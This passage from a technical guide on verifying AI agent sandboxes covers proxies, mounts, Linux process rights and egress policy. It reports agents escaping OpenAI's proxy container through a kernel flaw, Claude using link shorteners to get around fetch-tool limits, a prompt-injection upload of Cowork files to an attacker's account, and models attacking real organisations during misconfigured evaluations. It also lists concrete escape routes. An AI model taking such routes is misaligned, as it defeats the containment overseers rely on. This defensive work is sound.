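OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct route to the internet, but this limit depended on the proxy working correctly. The proxy and its operating system were therefore part of the trusted computing base. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the proxy without patching a known Linux kernel flaw that agents used on 19 July to escape the proxy's container. A stronger boundary around each sandbox would not have closed the route through the proxy, because the sandboxes were allowed to contact it. In the earlier model of remaining harm, everything the proxy can reach may belong to R, the set of effects within the sandbox's reach.

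Checking packages against approved hashes from a separate source reveals whether a mirror has substituted any, just as checking digests does for images. This does not prevent the mirror from relaying traffic or storing messages, so the mirror also needs its own limits.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) concludes that even a leftover upload credential can become shared memory for agents, and advises companies to assume that agents will find and use any resource within reach. Sandboxes' access to the package mirror should at least be read-only. Read-only access still leaves a channel between agents if the mirror is a proxy that fetches packages on demand, because one agent's request changes the cache and another may be able to detect the change. A company can avoid this by splitting the mirror into two servers. One downloads and checks packages but accepts no connections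 from sandboxes. The other serves a fixed collection to the sandboxes and has no route to the internet.

The library upgrade does not need a mirror during the task. Once somebody has approved the new lock file, the supervising program can place the listed archives in the sandbox before the agent starts, and the package manager can install them offline. If the agent later needs another package, it has to request it, and the request goes through the same approval.

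## Verifying what is mounted

The approved package archives for the library upgrade are on the host, so the supervising program can supply them through a mount. A mount makes a directory, file or device visible at a path inside the sandbox, deliberately exposing something from outside it. Neither the image digest nor the package comparison shows what else the host has shared, or whether the agent can change it.

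### How the file tree is assembled

Programs in the sandbox see a single directory tree, which combines a read-only base from the runtime image with the sandbox's own writable layer. On Linux, a file system called OverlayFS can do this. AI Engineer explains that when a program opens one of the image's files for writing, OverlayFS can copy the file into the writable layer, and the program then works on the copy. If the library's installation script alters the test program, other sandboxes created from the same image keep the original.

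A bind mount instead puts a live directory from the host into the tree, so a program that edits a file there edits the host's file. Docker makes bind mounts writable by default. A read-only bind mount blocks writes only through that one path. Programs on the host can still change the files during the task, and the sandbox may have another mount through which the same files are writable.

The local version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last mode suits someone who wants an agent to edit a folder of reports without accidentally deleting any. The agent can presumably still overwrite everything in a file, so this mode does not replace a backup.

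### A shared folder or a private clone

A coding agent has to change files, so read-only access to the repository is not enough. Docker Sandboxes, which run each agent in a microVM, offer three arrangements, described in Docker's *Isolation layers* and Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes*:

| Arrangement | What the agent edits | When changes reach the developer's folder | What the agent can read |
|---|---|---|---|
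| Direct mount | the developer's own files | immediately | everything in the folder |
| Private clone | a copy inside the microVM | after the developer fetches a branch and checks it out or merges it | everything in the folder |
| No host folder | files inside the microVM | after the developer pulls the work from a remote server | only what enters the sandbox by other routes |

A direct mount is convenient for a developer who watches the agent and edits alongside it. It is also easy to create by accident, because the usual start command mounts the current folder directly if the developer does not name a folder.

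The private clone protects the developer's files from changes but not from being read. The original folder remains mounted read-only, including files that Git ignores, such as a .env file with passwords. The developer has to choose the private clone when creating the sandbox and cannot switch an existing sandbox to it.

Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports of file misuse across 13 agent frameworks. It found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions. The researchers proposed a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area, where the user can correct them. A private clone does something similar for a Git repository.

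The library upgrade does not need the developer's folder. The supervising program can make a fresh clone of the committed files and mount that, which keeps ignored files and uncommitted work out of the sandbox.

### Grants that reach too far

Anthropic advises administrators to list the folders in which people work rather than let them mount a whole home directory. A home directory contains every project, but according to Anthropic it also contains SSH keys, which log the user in to other machines, and shell startup files, which run whenever the user opens a terminal. Read access therefore exposes credentials, and write access lets hostile code run later with the user's full rights. If administrators set no list, users can attach any folder to Cowork.

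Even a read-only credential file adds to P, the set of harmful effects that outside resources would accept, because code in the sandbox can copy the key. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so someone has to name each one. On Linux, it can also show commands a copy of the file with a placeholder for the secret, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value into permitted requests. If the pattern meant to find the secret matches nothing, the sandbox by default gives a warning and leaves the real file readable. Anthropic recommends a stricter setting when the file might contain a secret that the pattern could miss.

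A socket is an endpoint through which programs on one machine exchange messages, and it can appear in the file tree like a file. The most dangerous one to mount is the control socket of the host's container service. A program with access to it can ask the service to start a new container with the host's entire disk mounted, so the sandbox no longer limits it. Making the mount read-only does not help, because the program can send requests without changing the socket file. Docker avoids the problem by running a separate container service inside each microVM.

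Docker does forward the SSH agent's socket by default, if the host has one. The SSH agent is a program that holds the developer's keys and signs with them on request. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature. During the library upgrade, a malicious installation script could use this to log in to the code-hosting service as the developer, avoiding the limits of the narrow token issued for the task, if the network policy allowed the connection.

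Caches shared between tasks save downloads but let one task affect the next. A hostile script could replace a compiled file in the cache, and a later sandbox would run it. Docker's shared store of agent skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts, carries the same risk. Sandboxes mount the store read-only by default, but one with write access can change a script that all the others use. Docker therefore treats the sandboxes that share the store as one trust boundary. Giving each task its own cache avoids the risk, as does letting only a trusted program write to a shared cache.

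### Links out of an approved folder

A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path. If a program on the host checks that a requested path is in an approved folder before resolving any links in that path, it can open a file outside the folder. The program has to resolve every link first and then check the final path, as Anthropic does in Cowork.

Even then, somebody could replace the file with a link after the program checks it but before the program opens it. The Linux system call openat2 closes this gap because the kernel enforces the limit while opening the file. A trusted program can use openat2 to open only files beneath a given directory or to refuse symbolic links altogether.

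Hard links are harder to detect because each is just another name for the same file, with no target to resolve. If a file in the shared folder also has a name outside it, the agent can change the outside file through a path that looks legitimate. Docker acknowledges that its path-based rules cannot block this. Some package managers create hard links to save disk space, so a script that edits a library in one project could alter the same library in another. A private clone prevents such writes through the main work folder.

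### Files that the host trusts later

A sandbox can allow a write that becomes dangerous only later. Suppose the library's installation script adds a Git hook, a small program that Git runs at certain moments, to a directly mounted repository. When the developer next commits, Git runs the hook outside the sandbox with the developer's rights. Git's "diff" command would not show the hook beforehand, because Git does not track the folder where hooks are stored.

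Changed build scripts carry the same risk. Docker's list of files to review also includes editor settings, which can start tasks when the developer opens the project, and settings for AI tools, which can contain commands. Anthropic warns that a text instruction planted in an agent's memory file or a mounted folder will return each time the agent starts.

A private clone keeps hooks off the host, but commits can still carry changes to build scripts and workflow files. A workflow file can run on the company's test servers as soon as the agent pushes its branch, before anyone reviews the pull request. For the library upgrade, the code-hosting service could reject pushes that change workflow files, since the task doesn't require changing them.

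Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to many of these files, even inside a writable folder. The blocked files include Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files, editor settings and Git hooks, but not build scripts, which coding agents often have to edit.

An early version of this protection missed files that did not exist yet. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Claude Code on Linux did not protect its main project settings file if the file was absent at startup. Hostile code in the sandbox could create the file and add commands that would run with the user's rights the next time Claude Code started. Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw. While a command runs, Claude Code now puts an empty, read-only placeholder where a missing file would be.

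Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which confines the whole Claude Code process, still has a related limit on Linux. It builds its list of protected files once, at launch, so if the agent later creates a repository, that repository's hooks are not protected. On macOS, it checks each write as it happens. Anthropic advises users to review the writable paths after an unattended run and, on Linux, anything the session created.

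### Settings processed before the user agreed

When developers first open a folder in Claude Code, it asks whether they trust the folder, because the project's settings can include commands for Claude Code to run. Some versions processed a project's contents before the developer answered.

Public records describe three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), plugins for the package manager Yarn could run before the developer agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.39. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes the same problem with other project code, which version 1.0.111 fixed. In NVD's *CVE-2026-21852*, a project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests. Claude Code contacted that address before asking about trust, which could reveal the user's API key even if no project code ran. Version 2.0.65 fixed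 this.

All three flaws required the developer to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, but developers do that whenever they download a stranger's repository to review a proposed change. Rashidi classifies such flaws as a race between a check and an action, in which the action can come first. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement, and it recommends being as cautious about opening a project as about a request from the internet.

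The repair depends on the developer's answer. If the developer trusts a malicious folder, its settings still take effect. An agent may also change the settings in a folder that was safe when the developer agreed to trust it.

### Checking the mounts for one task

Before the agent starts, the supervising program lists the mounts that the library upgrade needs and compares them with those the sandbox has. On Linux, the host's kernel keeps a mount table for every process, including those in a container. The supervising program should read the table from the host, because hostile code in the sandbox could tamper with the command that displays it. An invented line might look like this:

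```
412 398 8:1 /approved /packages rw - ext4 /dev/sda1 rw
```

Arch Linux's *proc_pid_mountinfo(5)* and Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mountinfo(5)* explain the format. The directory /approved on the host's disk appears in the sandbox at /packages. The "rw" before the hyphen means this mount is writable, and the "rw" at the end means the whole file system is. A correct read-only mount would have "ro" in the earlier position but could still have "rw" at the end, because other mounts may write to the same disk. A check that looked only at the end of the line would then report the read-only mount as writable.

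With invented entries, and without the standard ones that the kernel provides, the comparison might produce this:

| Path in the sandbox | Needed | Effective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| / | approved image with a private layer, writable | same | match |
| /work | fresh clone for this task, writable | same | match |
| /packages | approved archives, read-only | approved archives, writable | wrong mode |
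| /tmp | private temporary storage, writable | same | match |
| /cache | none | cache shared by all tasks, writable | unexpected |
| /run/docker.sock | none | control socket of the host's container service | unexpected |

The socket alone is enough reason to reject the sandbox. With write access to /packages, an installation script could replace archives that the supervising program has already checked. Since the agent has not started, the supervising program can destroy the sandbox, correct the settings and create another.

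The host cannot read a microVM's mount table in this way, because the table is in the guest's kernel. The supervising program should instead check which directories the virtual machine monitor shares. An agent with administrator rights in the microVM can rearrange the mounts inside it but cannot add a host directory that the monitor does not share.

Once the new sandbox passes the comparison, the supervising program tries four operations. The last two use a harmless marker file that it has placed in the developer's home directory.

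1. It creates a file in /work and reads it back, which should succeed. Without this test, a broken sandbox that refused everything would seem secure.
2. It tries to create a file in /packages. This should fail, and the host's directory should contain no new file.
3. It tries to read the marker through its path on the host. This should fail because the path does not exist in the sandbox.
4. It puts a symbolic link to the marker in /work and asks the program that collects results on the host to export it. The program should refuse. The link leads nowhere inside the sandbox, but on the host it would lead to the real file.

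The first three tests have to run the same way as the agent's commands. According to Anthropic's instructions for testing Claude Code's sandbox, a command the user types at Claude Code's shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't test the sandbox. If a test fails and Claude Code offers to repeat it without the sandbox, the user should decline.

### Access that the mount table does not show

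A program can keep using a file or directory that was open before the sandbox's limits took effect, even if no mount leads to it. A 2024 flaw in runc, the software that starts many containers, worked this way. Rashidi reports that runc left open a reference to a host directory, which a container could use to reach the host's files. The supervising program can check for this by listing the open files of the sandbox's first process before any of the task's code runs.

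The table also shows a mount's mode but not the directory's contents, so it does not reveal a password file or a hard link inside an approved folder. And a process may be unable to write to a writable mount because the user it runs as lacks permission for the files.

Some sandboxes do not rely on mounts. Claude Code on macOS uses Seatbelt rules, so the mount table looks the same with or without the sandbox. In local Cowork sessions, the control loop runs outside the virtual machine, according to Anthropic, so the virtual machine's mount table does not show which files the loop can open. The loop and the virtual machine can reach different files. For example, if a Windows user connects a network drive after the virtual machine starts, the agent's file tools can open it but its shell commands cannot.

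## Verifying process rights

A program's process rights are its user identity, its privileges and the system calls it is permitted to make. Without the necessary rights, it can't change anything in a writable folder, even if it can see the folder. The kernel checks these rights when the program tries to open a file, stop another program or change a network setting. For the library upgrade, the agent has to edit files in /work, install packages there and run the tests. An ordinary user can do all of this, so the supervising program can remove nearly every other right before the agent starts.

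### Users and groups

Every Linux process has a numeric user ID and one or more group IDs, which the kernel compares with each file's owner, group and permissions. The administrator, root, has user ID 0. *capabilities(7)*, a page of the Linux manual, explains that root traditionally bypassed all of the kernel's permission checks. Running the agent as another user removes this exemption, but the agent can still do whatever that user's files and groups allow.

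Some of those groups can come from the image. In an example from Kubernetes' *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container*, the settings put a process in groups 3000 and 4000, but it also belongs to group 50000 because a file in the image assigns its user to that group. Kubernetes merges the two lists by default. If a mounted folder belongs to group 50000, the agent may be able to read or change it, even though the settings don't list that group. A strict option ignores the image's list. In early versions of this option, machines that did not support it still merged the lists without warning, but since Kubernetes 1.33 they reject the container.

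### Capabilities and ways to regain them

Linux divides root's powers into 41 capabilities, which are unrelated to capability tokens. For example, one lets a process set the clock and another lets it load code into the kernel. They differ greatly in strength. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting file systems, creating most kinds of namespace and dozens of other operations, and the manual says it could plausibly be called "the new root". Dropping the other 40 would achieve little if a process kept this one. Even with no capabilities, a process still has its ordinary file permissions and any files it already has open.

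A process can gain capabilities by starting a setuid program, which runs with the rights of the file's owner, not those of the user who starts it. If root owns the file, an ordinary user can become root this way. Once a process has the "no new privileges" flag, which it cannot clear, starting a program cannot give it rights it did not already have. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* points out that the flag does not block other ways of gaining rights. For instance, a process that already holds the capability to change its user ID can still use it.

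User namespaces are another such route. A user namespace gives a group of processes its own user IDs, so root inside a container can be an ordinary user on the host, which limits the damage if a process escapes. But Linux lets a process create a user namespace without any capability, and then grants it every capability inside the new namespace. Those capabilities do not apply to the host's own resources, but *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that they expose more kernel code to attack. A sandbox should therefore stop processes from creating user namespaces unless the task needs them.

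### Filters and access rules

Seccomp filters system calls. The filter examines each call's number and arguments, and can refuse the call or stop the process. For example, it can block mounting, but it cannot let a program open one file and not another, because the argument for a file's path is only an address in memory and the filter cannot read what is stored there. This is deliberate, because the program might change the path after the check. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering reduces the kernel code a program can reach, but other controls have to protect particular files.

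A program can use Landlock to restrict its own access to folders and network ports. It does not need administrator rights to do this, and it cannot remove the rules afterwards. Landlock's newest version can also restrict capabilities and namespaces, but Landlock cannot yet restrict some file operations, including changes to a file's permissions or owner. The recommended code skips any rule that an older kernel does not support and continues. That is reasonable for an application protecting itself against its own bugs, but a sandbox for an untrusted library should refuse to start if a required rule is missing.

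AppArmor and SELinux provide mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that a file's owner cannot override. These rules restrict a process only if the host supports them and the process has a profile or label. On a host with AppArmor turned off, Kubernetes will start a container without AppArmor restrictions if its settings do not mention a profile, but will not start it if they request the default profile. SELinux settings have no effect on a host without SELinux.

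The kernel enforces these controls, so a serious kernel flaw can defeat them all. In July 2026, Red Hat compared three copies of a coding agent. One ran as an unprivileged user with Landlock, dropped capabilities and a network proxy, one ran in a virtual machine, and one had both sets of protections. An exploit for a recent kernel flaw compromised the host of the first copy but failed against the two in virtual machines. The proxy stopped a separate attempt to send out data, but the virtual machine alone did not. Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product and tested only one kernel flaw.

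### Memory, processor time and processes

Linux limits the resources of a process or a user with rlimits, and those of a group of processes with cgroups. If a cgroup exceeds its memory limit, the kernel kills one or more of its processes. A processor limit slows the group down, and a process limit prevents it from starting more processes. None of these limits restricts which files the processes can change.

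A cgroup is better than an rlimit for limiting the number of processes. The rlimit counts all of a user's processes, so sandboxes that run as the same user can affect each other. A process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN or CAP_SYS_RESOURCE can exceed that limit. The supervising program should check the cgroup's values from the host and make sure code in the sandbox cannot edit them.

### What a new process inherits

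To start another program, a Linux process usually creates a copy of itself, called a child, with the same user, groups and capabilities. The child then replaces its code with the new program, and the kernel recalculates the child's capabilities. Seccomp filters, Landlock rules and the flag against new privileges remain in force, so the library's installation script cannot escape them by starting another program.

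The kernel keeps several sets of capabilities for each process. The effective set contains those it can use now, and the permitted set contains those it may make effective. The bounding set limits what an executable file can add, and the inheritable set can carry capabilities over to a new program. When an ordinary user starts a setuid program that belongs to root and has no capabilities of its own attached, the rule is

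new permitted set = inheritable set ∪ bounding set.

Project Atomic (2016) showed why this matters with a Docker container that ran as an ordinary user. Its effective capability set was empty, but its inheritable and bounding sets still contained the 14 capabilities of a default container, so a setuid program in the image could have restored all 14. If both sets are empty, the setuid program gains no capabilities. It can still make the process run as root, which owns most of the files in a typical image. The no_new_privs flag prevents that as well.

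Open files and connections also pass from parent to child. According to AI Engineer, the parent can prevent this by marking them for closing. If it doesn't, the new program can keep using them despite the sandbox's limits, because the kernel checks permission when a process opens a file but not each time it reads or writes. A process outside the sandbox can also pass an open file into it, and the file keeps the access it was opened with.

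Since some steps of the setup remove rights that others need, their order matters:

1. Close every file and connection the agent does not need, and clear secrets from its environment variables.
2. While the process is still root, set its groups and empty its inheritable and bounding sets. These steps require capabilities, which the kernel normally takes away when the process stops being root. If the user changed first, the process could be left with root's groups and a full bounding set.
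3. Change all of the process's user IDs to those of an ordinary user.
4. Set the flag against new privileges. Without it, the kernel will not let an ordinary process install a seccomp filter or Landlock rules. The flag can also prevent AppArmor or SELinux from tightening restrictions when the next program starts, so their rules need testing with the flag on.
5. Apply the Landlock rules, then the seccomp filter, which might otherwise block the calls needed for the earlier steps.
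6. Start the agent's program.

Container software normally performs most of these steps. The supervising program still has to check the result.

### Reading the status file

Linux provides a status file for every process, and *proc_pid_status(5)* explains its format. The table below compares a container with default settings with one that has no capabilities. The long mask in the first column comes from Kubernetes' documentation, and the other values are illustrative.

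| Line | Default container | All capabilities dropped | Stop the launch if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uid | 0 0 0 0 | 1000 1000 1000 1000 | any value is 0 |
| Gid | 0 0 0 0 | 3000 3000 3000 3000 | any value is 0 |
| Groups | 0 | 3000 | it includes an unapproved group |
| CapPrm, CapEff, CapBnd (permitted, effective, bounding) | 00000000a80425fb | 0000000000000000 | any digit is not 0 |
| CapInh, CapAmb (inheritable, ambient) | 0000000000000000 | 0000000000000000 | any digit is not 0 |
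| NoNewPrivs | 0 | 1 | it is 0 or missing |
| Seccomp | 0 | 2 | it is not 2 or is missing |

The Uid line has four values because Linux stores several user IDs for different purposes. All four matter because a process currently acting as an ordinary user may be able to switch back to root if another of its IDs is 0.

Each capability mask is a hexadecimal number in which every digit represents four capabilities. Reading a80425fb from right to left, the first digit is b, or 1011 in binary. Bits 0, 1 and 3 are therefore on, and bit 2 is off. Red Hat's *secure your containers one weird trick* lists the 14 capabilities in the same order as the bits:

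| Digit | Binary | Bits on | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1011 | 0, 1, 3 | change file owners; ignore file permissions; act as the owner of any file |
| f | 1111 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | keep setuid marks on changed files; signal any process; change group; change user |
| 5 | 0101 | 8, 10 | adjust capability sets; use network ports below 1024 |
| 2 | 0010 | 13 | send raw network packets |
| 4 | 0100 | 18 | change the root directory |
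| 0 | 0000 | none | none |
| 8 | 1000 | 27 | create device files |
| a | 1010 | 29, 31 | write to the audit log; attach capabilities to files |

The remaining digits are all 0. The container's other restrictions still limit these powers, but the second power would let the process ignore file permissions and change almost any file on a writable mount. The library upgrade needs none of the 14 powers, so its masks should contain only zeros.

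In another Kubernetes example, the mask is aa0435fb. Two digits have changed, turning on bits 12 and 25. Bit 12 allows the process to change network settings, including firewall rules, and bit 25 allows it to set the clock. A person could easily overlook such a small difference, so a program should compare the masks.

A value of 2 on the Seccomp line means that a filter is active, but does not show which calls it blocks. A value of 0 means there is no filter, and 1 means strict mode, in which the test suite could not run.

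As with the mount table, the supervising program should read the status file from the host if the container shares the host's kernel. In a microVM or under gVisor, it has to read the file inside the sandbox before any of the task's code runs. Either way, it should check a process started the same way as the agent's commands, because a command added to a running container can have different rights from the container's first process.

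The status file does not fully show what a process can do. According to Salaün, a process's capability sets can still include a capability that Landlock blocks, and only trying to use the capability shows the restriction. Capability masks of zero also do not stop a process from creating a user namespace. The supervising program should therefore check that one of the library's ordinary tests succeeds and that an attempt to create a user namespace fails. Trying to mount a file system would be a poor test of the seccomp filter, because an ordinary user cannot mount one even without the filter. To check the process limit, the supervising program can start harmless processes until the kernel refuses another.

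### The same requirements as an admission rule

The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox policy, which leaves images unchecked, does cover process rights. That part looks like this in a simplified notation:

```
applies to:      every container, including helpers

run as root:     no
privileged:      no
capabilities:    drop ALL, add none
limits:          processor time and memory

otherwise:       refuse
```

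"Privileged" is a container setting that gives access to the host's devices and turns off most other restrictions. Five of the developers' 17 forbidden test configurations break these lines.

The policy does not require the flag that stops processes from gaining new privileges, a seccomp filter or a limit on the number of processes. The strictest level of Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* requires the first two, but sets no resource limits and lets a container keep the capability to use low-numbered ports. Applying both sets of rules would leave only the number of processes unlimited.

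The policy's example of a compliant sandbox would fail the check in the status table. It specifies user 1000 but no group, so Kubernetes uses group 0. It also has no setting for new privileges, and Kubernetes' *no new privs* explains that the no-new-privileges flag is off by default for containers that run as an ordinary user. The danger is small because the example runs under gVisor with no capabilities. But sandboxes can pass admission with rights that nobody meant to grant, so the supervising program should still read the status file.

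According to Kubernetes' standards, restricting privileges matters less when a workload does not share the host's kernel. The Agent Sandbox policy still removes privileges as a second layer of protection. Januscape, the flaw that allowed escapes from virtual machines, supports this choice because an attacker needed administrator rights inside the virtual machine to exploit it.

### Removing a right or blocking a command

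Many agent products let users forbid commands by name. Suppose a developer adds the usual delete command to such a denylist to protect files outside /work. The software around the model checks each command the agent proposes against the list and blocks any match. But a script or another program can delete the same files without using that command. The software also never checks what the library's installation script does, because the agent proposes only the installation, and the script then makes its own requests to the kernel.

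Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 command denylists published on GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the class of bypass. Adding more names would not solve the problem, because whoever writes the list has to anticipate every program that can produce the forbidden effect.

If the agent's user has no permission to change files outside /work, the kernel stops any program running as that user from deleting them, including programs written after the rules were set. However, this restriction cannot distinguish a useful change from a harmful one within the same folder. The agent must be able to replace files in /work, so its process rights also let it discard a test that the developer wanted to keep. A denylist can help there by catching an obvious mistake before the command runs, as long as nobody relies on it to stop hostile code.

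## Verifying network policy

Removing a process's rights does little to stop an agent from sending data out. An ordinary user with no capabilities can still connect to any address the network allows, so the library's test suite could read the repository and upload it. The network policy determines which destinations a sandbox may contact and by which route. It mainly governs egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox.

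The library upgrade needs little outbound network access, because the supervising program has already supplied the repository and the package archives. If the control loop runs outside the sandbox, nothing inside has to contact the model either, so the agent only needs to reach the code-hosting service, where it pushes its branch and opens the pull request.

### One request, from the sandbox to the service

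Suppose the tests have passed and the agent runs a command to open the pull request at code.example, an invented address for the service. In a design like Docker's, a proxy on the host relays all outbound connections. The request then goes through five steps:

1. **Name resolution.** The command, or the proxy on its behalf, looks up the numeric address of code.example. Docker sends lookups from the sandbox to an internal resolver that enforces the network policy. An unrestricted resolver could leak data, because a lookup can travel to whoever runs the domain, and a program can hide data in the name it asks for.
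2. **Proxy.** The command sends its request to the proxy, which should be the only way out.
3. **Destination check.** The proxy compares the destination with the policy. If the connection uses TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, the proxy can normally read the domain name at the start but not the page or operation requested. To see those, it has to decrypt the traffic, using its own certificate that the sandbox trusts, and open a second encrypted connection to the service.
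4. **Credential.** If the request matches a rule, the proxy adds the token for this task.
5. **Access decision.** The service checks whether the token covers opening a pull request in company/billing, as it would for any other caller.

The program supplies the domain name in the third step, and it could name code.example while directing the connection to a different machine. The proxy should therefore look up the name itself and connect to the address it finds. Some protocols do not supply a name at the start. A client for the Postgres database, for example, opens an unencrypted connection and then switches to TLS. The cloud company Vercel had to adapt its sandbox firewall to wait for that switch before applying the policy.

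The proxy also has less information about a request than the service does. According to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, the firewall can match a request's host name, path, method, query and headers. A Git push over HTTPS has the repository name in its path and the branch name in its body. A firewall rule could therefore allow pushes only to the company/billing repository, but the service would have to check that the branch name begins with upgrade/.

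### A credential the agent never holds

Code in a sandbox can copy any credential stored there, so Docker keeps the real value outside, and Claude Code can do the same for credential files. The program inside sends a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with the real value after checking the network policy.

Hostile code can still send its own requests through the proxy while the sandbox is running, and the proxy will add the token to those too. The token should therefore be narrow, and the proxy should add it only to requests the task needs. In a simplified notation, the network policy for the library upgrade might be:

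```
permit:      HTTPS to code.example, for company/billing only
             read, push, open pull request
credential:  replace the placeholder with the task token,
             refuse any other credential
redirects:   check each new address as a new request
forbid:      private, loopback, link-local and metadata addresses

otherwise:   refuse
```

Protecting a credential does not by itself restrict where data can go. In a sample policy from Vercel's *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan*, the firewall adds a token to requests to one AI service and allows requests to every other destination without one. Code in that sandbox could upload the repository anywhere, even though it could not copy the token.

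Docker's proxy adds credentials only to web traffic. Other connections, such as SSH, still go through the policy check, but the developer has to supply their credentials another way, for example through the forwarded SSH agent. The library upgrade can avoid the risk of supplying credentials outside the proxy by pushing over HTTPS and leaving SSH closed.

### Default refusal and the other routes

Sandbox products differ in their default network policies. Docker blocks outbound connections unless a rule allows them, while Vercel allows unrestricted access to the public internet. If someone forgets to set a policy for the library upgrade, the push fails in Docker's sandbox but works in Vercel's, where the open connection may go unnoticed.

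Even when a policy refuses connections by default, its rules can permit more than anyone intended. Collabnix's *Network Control and Proxy-Managed Credentials* explains that add-ons for Docker's sandboxes can add their own allowed domains to the existing policy. Docker also warns that its default list contains broad wildcards, such as one for all of googleapis.com, which covers many services besides AI. The supervising program should therefore read the rules in force, which Docker can list with a single command, as well as the file it submitted.

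The policy also has to cover every route out. Programs often learn about a proxy from an environment variable, which they can ignore, so the network must block any traffic that bypasses the proxy or redirect it to the proxy. Docker redirects ordinary TCP connections, blocks ICMP (the protocol behind "ping") and disables UDP unless the user turns it on. A firewall with rules only for IPv4, the older form of internet address, can leave IPv6 open.

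An agent may also be able to get around its network policy through other sandboxes or tools. Docker prevents its sandboxes from contacting one another directly, so an agent cannot use another sandbox's wider access that way. But some of the tools an agent can call run on the host, outside the sandbox, with the host's permissions. If one of them fetches web pages, the agent can reach the web through it, even if the sandbox's own policy blocks web access. OpenAI's agents got out through a package proxy that they were allowed to contact.

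A network policy can change during a task. Vercel suggests allowing internet access to install packages and blocking it before untrusted code runs, but install scripts may also be untrusted. The library upgrade can reverse this order because its packages are already in the sandbox. The supervising program refuses all connections during installation and testing, and allows access to code.example only during the push. By then the library's scripts may have altered the tools in the sandbox or left processes running, so it is safer to push from a fresh sandbox that contains only the finished changes.

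### Redirects, private addresses and metadata services

A redirect is a reply that sends the client to another address. If a program in the sandbox follows one, the proxy checks the next request too. The risk is greater when a component outside the sandbox follows redirects for the agent and checks only the first address. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A component that follows redirects for the agent has to check every new address, and it should never forward a credential to a different host.

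Private addresses belong to machines inside a home or company network, loopback addresses refer to the machine itself, and link-local addresses work only on the machine's own network segment. An allowlist of names can miss all three, because whoever controls a domain chooses the address it points to. An approved name could point to an internal database that the proxy can reach but the sandbox cannot. The proxy should therefore check the numeric address after the lookup and connect to that same address, since a second lookup might return a different one. An earlier version of Docker's *Default security posture* lists all three kinds of address as blocked.

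The proxy should refuse requests to the addresses of cloud metadata services, even when a broader rule would permit them. A virtual machine in the cloud can usually get its settings, and often temporary credentials to its cloud account, from a metadata service at a fixed link-local address. If the proxy runs on such a machine and forwards a request to that address, code in the sandbox may obtain the host's credentials. NVD's *CVE-2026-44578* describes a similar flaw in some servers built with the web framework Next.js, which attackers could use to forward requests to internal or metadata services. The host's cloud account should also have few rights, in case the proxy fails to block such a request.

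### The approved domain in Claude Cowork

A connection to an approved address can still do something nobody approved. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's programming interface, so its allowlist included api.anthropic.com. An outside researcher showed Anthropic how to misuse this. A malicious file in the user's work folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist.

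Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a grant of every function behind that domain, where it had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Allowing api.anthropic.com had meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account. In the earlier model of remaining harm, the approved domain put the upload in R, the set of effects within reach, and the attacker's key put it in P, the set of effects the resource would accept. Narrowing the user's credential would not have helped, because the attack did not use it.

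The fix is a new proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests with the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But a program with administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. A proxy on the host would be harder to reach, but it would have to match each token to its sandbox.

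The library upgrade has the same weakness if its policy allows code.example without further restrictions. Anyone can open an account on a public code-hosting service, so a hostile script could use an attacker's token to push the private repository to the attacker's account. The policy above blocks this by refusing other credentials and limiting requests to company/billing.

An approved server can also pass data on without anyone intending it to. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports an October finding that a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox could let data reach an unapproved destination this way.

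### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, had noticed that the declared configuration (what the settings or instructions describe) differed from the effective configuration (what the running system applies).

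Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, involving six runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the activity.

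Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident from January, bringing the total to seven runs. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial pass had flagged, and found no other case of similar severity.

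| Model | Route to the internet | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
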